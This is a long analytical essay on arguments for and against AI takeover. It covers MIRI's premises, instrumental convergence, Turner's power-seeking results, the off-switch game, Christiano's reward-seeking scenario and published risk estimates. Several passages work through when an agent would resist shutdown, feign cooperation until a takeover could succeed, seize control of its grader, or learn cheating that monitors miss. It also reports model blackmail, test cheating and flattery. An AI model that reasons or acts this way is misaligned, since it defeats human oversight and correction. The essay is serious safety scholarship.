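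1. Developers grow AI systems rather than engineer them. They adjust billions of weights until the outputs are good, and they can't read a system's goals off the weights or write goals into them. This stays true only as long as nobody finds a reliable way to inspect a model for bad goals and remove them.
2. Training on ever harder problems produces systems that pursue objectives persistently. The argument needs objectives that outlast the task in hand, and not just stubbornness while working on it.
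3. Those objectives will not be the ones the developers wanted. Being slightly off is not enough here. The objectives must be so far off that people have no place in the world that best satisfies them.
4. For almost any such objective, it helps to have more resources and to stop people from interfering. This assumes that the AI doesn't give much weight to what people want it to do.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, including whatever safeguards and weaker AI systems people have on their side.
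6. People can't solve the problem by trial and error, because the first serious failure would be the last. For this to hold, what people learn from weaker systems must carry over badly to stronger ones.

If all six hold, then everyone dies no matter who builds the superintelligence or why.

Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, ends up with 0.9⁶, or about 53%, for the conclusion. At 80% each, the result is about 26%. Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks people who split a claim into stages forget how much the truth of the earlier stages should raise their estimate of the later ones, and so can make almost anything look unlikely. That is a fair warning about how people do the calculation, but the confidence expressed in the book's title requires about 99% for each premise, and some premises are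 much better supported than others.

The premise about persistence is among the less settled ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that demanding better performance on new and difficult problems turns an AI into "the sort of thing that plots and plans". Their example is OpenAI's o1 model, which found during a hacking exercise that a server it needed wasn't running and started the server itself through an open port. The reviewer objects that an AI does nothing when people leave it alone. That is true of a bare model, but developers run agents in loops that keep them going until the task is finished. A better objection is that an agent can work relentlessly on a task and then stop, without having any goals for what happens afterwards.

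Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an "easy call" that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but a "hard call" how it would win. They compare this to chess, where anyone can be sure that the program Stockfish will beat a human champion without being able to predict its moves. They also think that an AI about as capable as a moderately gifted genius might be enough to win, since it could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. The chess comparison leaves out that both players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start with very few resources.

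### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals can in principle vary independently, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. It could be human welfare, but it could equally be counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis is now the standard reply to the many people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that killing everyone is wrong.

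The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom can accept Parfit's view that such a man would be irrational, because the man might still be brilliant at planning. He argues similarly that even if there are objective moral facts, and everyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine could be an excellent planner and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He allows for a few minor exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have room for a complicated goal, or one so strongly motivated to become stupid that it might not stay intelligent for long.

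The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute, but it is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk slide from this claim to a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in the AI systems people actually build. I think the thesis removes one reason for optimism, but the rest of the argument still has to supply a reason for pessimism, based on how developers train these systems.

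### The shutdown example

A goal that is harmless in itself can still give an agent a reason to do harm. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers designed it very carefully. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system whose designers hadn't explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued more briefly that if you want to play good chess, and you can't play while you are off, you should try to stay on. He had expected audiences to start thinking about safe designs, but some people stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

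Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which he stated for a wide range of final goals and situations, but not all. He listed five shared means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) explains the wish to keep one's goals with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. An AI with a bad goal would have the same reason to refuse a correction.

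A small calculation shows how the shutdown argument works. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at V and thinks there is a probability p that people will shut it down first. It can prevent this at a cost c, measured in the same units as V. If it does nothing, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it resists, it gets V − c. Resisting is better whenever

pV > c.

With p = 0.1, V = 100 and c = 5, doing nothing is worth 90 and resisting is worth 95, so the agent resists. The inequality doesn't depend on the task, which could be curing a disease or counting sand.

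The result depends on several assumptions about the agent. It picks whatever has the highest expected value, it cares about something that happens after shutdown, and nobody else will finish the task if it can't. It also needs an easy, reliable way to resist. If resistance works only with probability q, the condition becomes pqV > c, and with q = 0.4 the left-hand side drops to 4 and the agent gives in. Most importantly, the agent puts no value on letting people decide. If it valued deference at 6, it would weigh a gain of 10 against a total loss of 11 and accept the shutdown.

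Russell proposes changing V instead, by making the machine uncertain about what people want. If people try to switch it off, it treats this as evidence that finishing the task would be a mistake. It then loses little or even gains by shutting down, so it has no reason to resist.

So the argument doesn't rule out an agent that accepts correction, and the disagreement is about how hard it is to make one. In a 2015 paper called "Corrigibility", Soares and other MIRI researchers examined several designs and found none that met all their requirements. One difficulty is that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it gains too little from it, and may try to bring it about if it gains too much. Developers of present-day models don't write down numbers like V, which makes it harder to know what the calculation implies for those models.

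Resources raise a similar problem. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but a strict maximiser with no better use for the resources would keep checking. People would be an obstacle to such an agent because they are made of atoms it could use, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and because they might interfere with it.

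Bostrom's thesis has exceptions that popular versions tend to omit. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to do it, or for agents that face rivals of similar power. Both conditions apply to AI systems today. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out how an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that leave more options open later, but he did not find a tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default.

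### What Turner and his co-authors proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. The paper is about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where each action leads to a new state with some fixed probability. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

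They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent cannot leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between two such states, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

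Turner and colleagues' main results concern what "most" reward functions favour, where "most" means most of the ways to shuffle any given reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in state A or in state B, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being switched off in the other four. If there were 999 other places to end up, it would avoid being switched off in 99.9% of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. A player who dies immediately is stuck on one final screen, while a survivor can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

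This is a good answer to people who think the whole worry comes from imagining machines as humans, because the tendency comes from the layout of the environment and the agent needs no survival instinct. But power isn't always worth having. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small world where one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to three states where the agent can stay, while the other gives more direct access to two of them. The more powerful route is therefore optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and for other goals it is a detour.

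Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems cover optimal policies, while learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise. They also noted that designers don't choose reward functions at random. A designer can deliberately choose one that favours shutting down on request, though such functions may be rare among the possible ones.

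Turner later became more doubtful that this kind of reasoning applies to trained models. In a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not produce a system that seeks reward. If he is right, knowing which policies would maximise a reward function doesn't help much in predicting what a network trained with it will do. In a follow-up paper that year, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, but those results also involve counting possible settings, and training doesn't choose settings at random.

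His overall outlook changed too. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that until late 2021 he put the chance of doom at around 80 to 85% if people developed human-level AI. He began to rethink this in 2022 after meeting Quintin Pope, another researcher at his university, and now thinks technical alignment has gone very well. He still thinks companies are developing AI too quickly. His change of mind is a reason not to cite the theorem as proof that trained models will seek power, though it doesn't make the theorem false.

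### The argument from evolution

If neither orthogonality nor the theorem can show what goals trained systems will have, the argument needs other support, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly rely on evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet few people want above all to have as many as possible. They want things that used to go along with having more descendants. People who liked the taste of sugar ate more energy-rich food and survived more often, but this didn't make them care about energy as such. When chemists developed sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, people happily consumed it.

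Selection and training with reward both act on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour as long as the environment doesn't change. For example, one AI might want people to do well and another might want them to express approval. If being helpful is the only way to get approval, both act alike and receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently when they have more options. AI Frontiers describes the worry that an AI seeking expressions of happiness might find that drugging people works better than helping them.

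Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect the motives that emerge to be as hard to foresee as a peacock's tail, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Evolution shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce an intelligent creature that wants something else, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens or how large the difference will be. Most parents love their children, so human motives still partly reflect what evolution selected for.

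Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think the comparison with natural selection is a bad one. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the question. They point out that natural selection can only change genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. They consider a child's upbringing a closer match for training. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training to breeding animals for a particular trait.

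MIRI answers that developers can adjust weights precisely without controlling a system's motives, because they don't know which weights would amount to a sincere wish to help and can only reward outward signs of it, such as human approval. The comparison with upbringing is also weak because children are born with many social instincts that other humans share, and a new network lacks them. Still, Barnett and colleagues have identified a real difference, which makes evolution much weaker evidence that training will almost certainly fail than that it could fail.

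### Only one chance

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with superintelligence because of what they call the gap between before and after. Researchers can test their ideas only before the gap, while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but the ideas have to work after it, when an attempt to kill everyone would succeed.

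Testing an AI while it is weak could be misleading, because an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence, since being destroyed would prevent it from achieving anything. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It cooperates until its chance of success exceeds 40%, then attempts a takeover. Its goals are the same throughout, and at a 1% or a 30% chance it behaves just like an AI with good intentions.

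Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp gap. They see a long middle range between a powerless system and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft in this range because nobody could easily shut it down, but it couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range, with people noticing and correcting problems along the way. They argue that this process has already made language models much more controllable since GPT-1.

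Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy about keeping dragons as slaves. They say it makes little difference whether the dragons grow slowly or quickly, because once grown "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so the analogy is no evidence of how much the speed of growth matters. The numerical example is more useful. It supports MIRI's point that good behaviour from a weak system proves little, but it also suggests why there might be warnings. Different systems would have different goals and different estimates of their chances, and some would probably move too early and get caught. People could then learn from a real case, unless correcting those systems only trained later ones to wait.

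A weak version of the one-chance claim is therefore almost certainly true. At some point a system will have its first real opportunity to take over, and nobody will have tested it in quite that situation. How much this matters depends on how different that system is from earlier ones. A comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* makes the same point, saying that without some radical discontinuity, MIRI's case is plausible but not certain. MIRI has often cited human history as a precedent for such a discontinuity, because human abilities grew rapidly while the goals that evolution had selected for fell behind. Quintin Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. He argues that nearly everything a person learned used to be lost when they died, and that progress sped up once people could pass more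 of it on, whereas AI developers already keep what their models learn.

MIRI's defenders say that present alignment work is relevant but insufficient. In the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, asked how they can be so sure it will stay insufficient, even with help from AI systems close to human level and extra time gained by keeping those systems under control. Another commenter asked in return why anybody should be confident that the work will be sufficient. That doubt may justify great caution, but it doesn't establish that everyone dies. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research similarly complained in the same discussion that the book had emphasised a claim it failed to justify, when much weaker claims were the ones that mattered for decisions.

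### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues object more generally that the argument rests on parables and analogies and makes no predictions anyone could check before it is too late. They ask for a theory that makes some testable claim about weaker systems, not for evidence from an existing superintelligence. They say Yudkowsky and Soares have instead reinterpreted each new development to fit what they already believed, and they compare the result to theology.

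MIRI's first reply is that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there, as with the chess program. This is sometimes true, but people are confident that Stockfish will win because it has won a very large number of games, and superintelligence has no such record. MIRI's second reply is that evidence does exist. In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in current models, including blackmail in test scenarios, regular cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery of users. They think these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" would predict.

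Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but it does little to weaken the underlying argument, which only requires that a system's goals differ from the ones its developers intended. A commenter on their essay noted that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because their preferences might be selfish. But a list of failures can't support the claim that good motives are vanishingly unlikely, since the same models mostly do what their developers wanted. MIRI would have a stronger case if it named, in advance, results from ordinary models that would make it less pessimistic.

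### Whether models have already learned human values

The most natural candidate for such a result is that current models seem to understand human values rather well, which critics say was supposed to be the hard part. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that human values are extremely complicated and that people can't see this complexity by looking inward. They suggested that an AI might have to learn the values by observing people and asking them questions. Language models have learned a great deal about these values from text. A model asked how to get a grandmother out of a burning house won't suggest blowing up the building.

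MIRI replies that a superintelligence would of course understand human values, and that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about them. Each side can quote the 2010 paper, which treats the complexity of values as a central problem but also says that the challenge is to select an AI that "prefers to be Friendly". Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's friendly words are poor evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it produced them. They argue that many different goals could lead a model to play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would have terrible results if a much more powerful system pursued them.

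Barnett and colleagues find this reasoning far too convenient. They argue that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office could conceivably be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should think so without specific evidence. Models also behave well across millions of conversations that don't match anything in their training.

How much those conversations prove depends on whether they are independent evidence. Suppose a model with good motives behaves well 99% of the time, and a model with bad motives, trained to seem friendly, does so 95% of the time. One good response multiplies the odds of good motives by only 99/95, or about 1.04. A hundred independent good responses would multiply them by about 62. But if a model behaves well because it knows that people are checking, the hundredth response adds almost nothing to the first. The comparison with a colleague fails here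 too, because nobody trained the colleague to look harmless. The most informative observations would come from situations that developers hadn't trained for, in which the model could gain by misbehaving and had no reason to think anyone was watching.

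## The view that the risk is high but can be reduced

Many researchers who take an AI takeover seriously don't think it is close to certain. They agree with MIRI that a superintelligence with bad goals could defeat humanity, but they expect to learn useful things from weaker systems first, and they think better training, closer monitoring and extra time could reduce the risk. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued for this view for about a decade. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) remembers the field as having two main thinkers for much of that time. Yudkowsky thought alignment would need new theory about how agents work, while Christiano thought people had a reasonable chance of aligning AI built with ordinary methods.

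Christiano now sounds far more alarmed than that description suggests. On 9 November 2026 he opened the first of three Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto named after Geoffrey Hinton, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His roles could bias him either way. At OpenAI he helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's directors, so he has reasons to go easy on the company. He also runs a safety organisation, and Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps such organisations to raise money.

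In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. If an ordinary person or Donald Trump wanted to stop them, it would be like one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people could well die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep the environment habitable. But his definition doesn't require any deaths, and he would consider even a bloodless takeover terrible because people would no longer govern themselves. An incident that people manage to stop doesn't count, however alarming it is.

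### Why training might produce systems that want high scores

MIRI expects the motives of trained systems to be as hard to predict as a peacock's tail. Christiano is more specific. Because developers train agents to maximise reward, he thinks the agents may come to pursue high scores or something closely correlated with them, such as passing the tests or satisfying the grader.

Christiano's argument starts from the gap between the score and the work, which makes reward hacking possible. A model that tries to do what its developers meant will exploit this gap only by accident. A model that tries to maximise its score will look for such gaps, so it will score at least as well on most tasks and better on some. Over many tasks, training favours the second model. Turner's objection that reward need not create a desire for reward still applies, because the argument works only if score-seeking is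 among the things the model actually tries.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes how an AI agent's wish for high scores could lead it to try to take over the world. If a task is hard enough, an agent's best option may be to take control of the grading. The developers would undo this if they found out, so the agent has a reason to hide it or to stop them. It might end up compromising the whole company to protect its score, and then go further to protect its hold on the company. According to the 80,000 Hours introduction, Christiano thinks the agents in the July 2026 incident went through much the same stages, but without treating humans as obstacles to overcome or trying to take over completely.

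Mowshowitz also lists better endings. The agent might get its reward and lose interest in the computers, it might consider the plan too risky, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could snowball. The outcome depends heavily on how long the agent cares about its score. An agent that wants a high score on one task has to protect the result only until the score is recorded, but one that wants high scores indefinitely has a reason to keep control.

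Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but 80,000 Hours says that models then "sometimes" learn to cheat more cleverly. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) drops the "sometimes" and presents this as what punishment always does. A small example shows why the word matters. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, while a monitor gives −1 to any attempt in which it notices cheating. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Cheating always passes the tests, but the monitor catches 80% of careless cheating and 10% of careful cheating. The average rewards are:

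- honest work: 0.3
- careless cheating: 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6
- careful cheating: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

Training then makes careless cheating rarer and careful cheating more common, so the developers see fewer cases and may think they have fixed the problem. A penalty larger than 6 would make honest work the better choice. If the monitor caught only 1% of careful cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 69. Monitors also flag honest work by mistake, and if this one flagged honest attempts at the same rate as careful cheating, no penalty would be large enough.

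Penalties for cheating can work if the monitor is good. They can also work if the model never tries careful cheating during training, because reward can strengthen only what a model does. Developers can check whether a penalty has removed the cheating or hidden it by keeping a second, different monitor out of training and running it afterwards.

### A machine that is uncertain what people want

Stuart Russell thinks developers go wrong earlier, when they give a machine a fixed objective. In one of his thought experiments, a robot reduces the acidity of the oceans by a method that asphyxiates everyone. His alternative in *Human Compatible* has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Russell intends these principles to guide developers rather than to be programmed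 into the machine. One possible technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers what people want from what they do.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out what this would mean for shutdown in a 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". A robot is considering an action that would be worth u to a human, but it doesn't know u. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who does know u, lets it go ahead when u is positive and switches it off otherwise. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so it compares the expected values:

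- acting: E[u]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(u, 0)]

Since max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, its average can't be lower than that of either alternative:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to u being +10 and 0.2 to u being −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a separate preference for obedience.

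The robot no longer has this reason if it is certain of u. If it is sure that u is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10 to it, so even a slight disadvantage to waiting will make it act, even if it is wrong about u.

The result also assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose that, whatever u is, the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. In the example, waiting is now worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. A robot that has to answer to a less reliable human does better by ignoring the switch. The two failures make each other worse:

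| Robot's confidence that u is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

MIRI's main objection, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot moves down this table as it learns about people, gaining less from letting them decide. This is harmless if it has learned the right values, but if it misinterprets human behaviour, it may become confident about the wrong values and treat an attempt to switch it off as a human mistake. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, published examples in which programmers' errors in the machine's model of human preferences removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Yudkowsky's MIRI talk *AI Alignment* also lists agents with suspend buttons as an alignment subproblem.

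Russell wants the machine to give at least a small probability to every logically possible human preference, so that it never becomes completely certain. This would be enough to stop it from overriding people who never made mistakes, provided that waiting had no downside. It may not be enough for real people, because at 99% confidence the machine already overrides anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

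The off-switch game refutes the idea that any machine with a goal must resist being switched off. It applies less well to the machines companies build, because it assumes a robot whose goal is already to do what is best for the human. Developers instead train language models to maximise a score, which is close to the fixed objective Russell warned about.

### What the probability estimates refer to

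Christiano told his audience that any number for the risk of takeover "is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Nobody has a model that produces one, and there is no set of similar past cases to count. He said the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the actual risk is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high with realistic policy responses.

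Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also gave a figure for the risk in a post that appears in Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. Tegmark gave his estimate to CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports Hinton's comment on the same risk.

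| Person | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Not stated | People build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
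| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Tegmark, September 2026 | People lose control of AI | "Next few decades" | Unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots | "Way above 50%" |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Hubinger and Hinton are estimating the chance that everybody dies, which is only one way a loss of control could end, so the same person should normally give it a lower probability than loss of control itself. The periods matter just as much. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 15% over three years adds up to about 42% over ten, so Christiano's 15% may be more pessimistic than it looks beside a 10% estimate for a decade.

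Two of the estimates also depend on a condition, so Christiano's coin flip is not his overall forecast. If someone gives a 20% chance to the fastest path of development, with a 50% risk of takeover, and an 80% chance to slower paths, with a 6% risk, their overall risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%. Christiano didn't give these inputs, but they show that his coin flip and his 15% needn't conflict.

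Even one person's estimates are hard to compare over time. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that Christiano had more than doubled his September estimate of 4%. On the podcast, he said the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His earlier estimate also fits that description, since 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%, so he may have changed his mind less than the headline implies. He probably did become more worried, though. Infobae reports that in two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, on evidence he had little confidence in.

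His most quoted line was that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. For AI to overtake it, the chance of dying in an AI accident would have to exceed about 20%, since cancer would then cause a quarter of the remaining 80%. The line is therefore less extreme than it sounds, but it covers a lifetime, so it is another figure that shouldn't be averaged with the rest.

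Even if these people had answered better-matched questions, their answers wouldn't be independent, because they read the same reports and know one another's arguments. People who worry about AI are also probably more likely to publish a number. The estimates are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of its size.

### Where this view leaves MIRI's

Christiano and MIRI agree about more than their reputations suggest. In his September statement, Christiano says that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. He and MIRI's leaders disagree mainly about whether people can achieve that alignment with methods that grow out of present ones. Christiano thinks they might, and MIRI's leaders think they won't.

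Part of Christiano's reason used to be that he expected gradual progress. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", he predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. People would then have some time with systems that were powerful but not yet unstoppable. That period may be short. He now thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, companies could make more algorithmic progress than in the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He says his most obvious forecasting error was to expect slower progress. Each new system might still be only a little stronger than the last, but people need time to test one before the next arrives. The less time they have, the more his view resembles MIRI's in practice, and he too now wants companies to slow down.

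Christiano doesn't claim to have a solution. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he expects training on human feedback to "probably break down at some point", and he puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. Antena 3 reports him saying that nobody has yet shown that two other methods work: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and monitoring models' written reasoning. He hopes that several partial fixes together will work, at least for long enough to find something better.

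Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, takes a similar view of the companies' plans. He told Reed (2026) that combining safeguards could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only 0.8% of those actions get past all three, but the figure is 20% if whatever lets a model beat one safeguard also lets it beat the others. Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and safeguards that previously failed independently could then start to fail together.

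MIRI and Christiano also disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Christiano told reporters that recent incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", and that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. He uses such cases to estimate the danger and to find out which fixes work. Some people are much more optimistic about this method. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers found and fixed the causes of crashes one by one without a grand theory. Decker expects alignment to happen by default.

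Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. They then plan to make a million copies of him, strong enough to fight back. The demons can infer very little about what the copies will do from his good behaviour until then. The story is a version of MIRI's case against learning from weak systems, and a good answer to anyone who would rely on a system's past good behaviour.

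But AI developers can put many copies of a model in staged situations where escape seems possible, change its training and run the test again, and read at least some of its reasoning. Alexander's demons apparently don't try any of this. Such tests could catch a model that is only waiting for a chance to escape, as long as it can't tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

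## The critics: those who find the scenario confused, and those who find it a distraction

Scott Alexander wrote his story about the demons for a blogger who expects alignment to happen by default. His main opponent in the autumn of 2026 was Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who thinks most takeover scenarios are confused from the start. Other critics spend little time on whether machines could take over, and object that the takeover scenario benefits AI companies and draws attention away from harm those companies already do. Many people hold both views, and essays often mix them, but showing who gains from a warning does not show that the warning is false.

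### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Pinker set out his doubts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and has repeated them since. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called the discussion "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, and complained that its participants pile one dubious assumption on another.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates reward zingers and reduce a complicated issue to two sides. He apologised for any offence but still called most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an AI that makes only paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. He also gave four arguments. Alexander answered soon afterwards,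 and Pinker replied at much greater length in Quillette magazine on 23 November.

Pinker's first objection is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. That comparison works as a measure only if children develop along a single dimension.

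Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. His argument requires only that this process eventually passes the human level. He cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity either. A snake, for example, may be very long but only a few inches tall. But a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks "more intelligent" is just as clear in extreme cases, even if it is vague in close ones.

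He also has evidence that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

The 80% figure shows that many abilities have risen together under present training, which is most of what Alexander needs for his argument. It doesn't show that a single faculty underlies them, or that abilities the benchmarks don't measure will rise too. Among children aged four to eighteen, vocabulary, shoe size and long-jump distance rise together because all three increase with age. AI models differ in a similar way, since newer ones have usually had more computing power and data.

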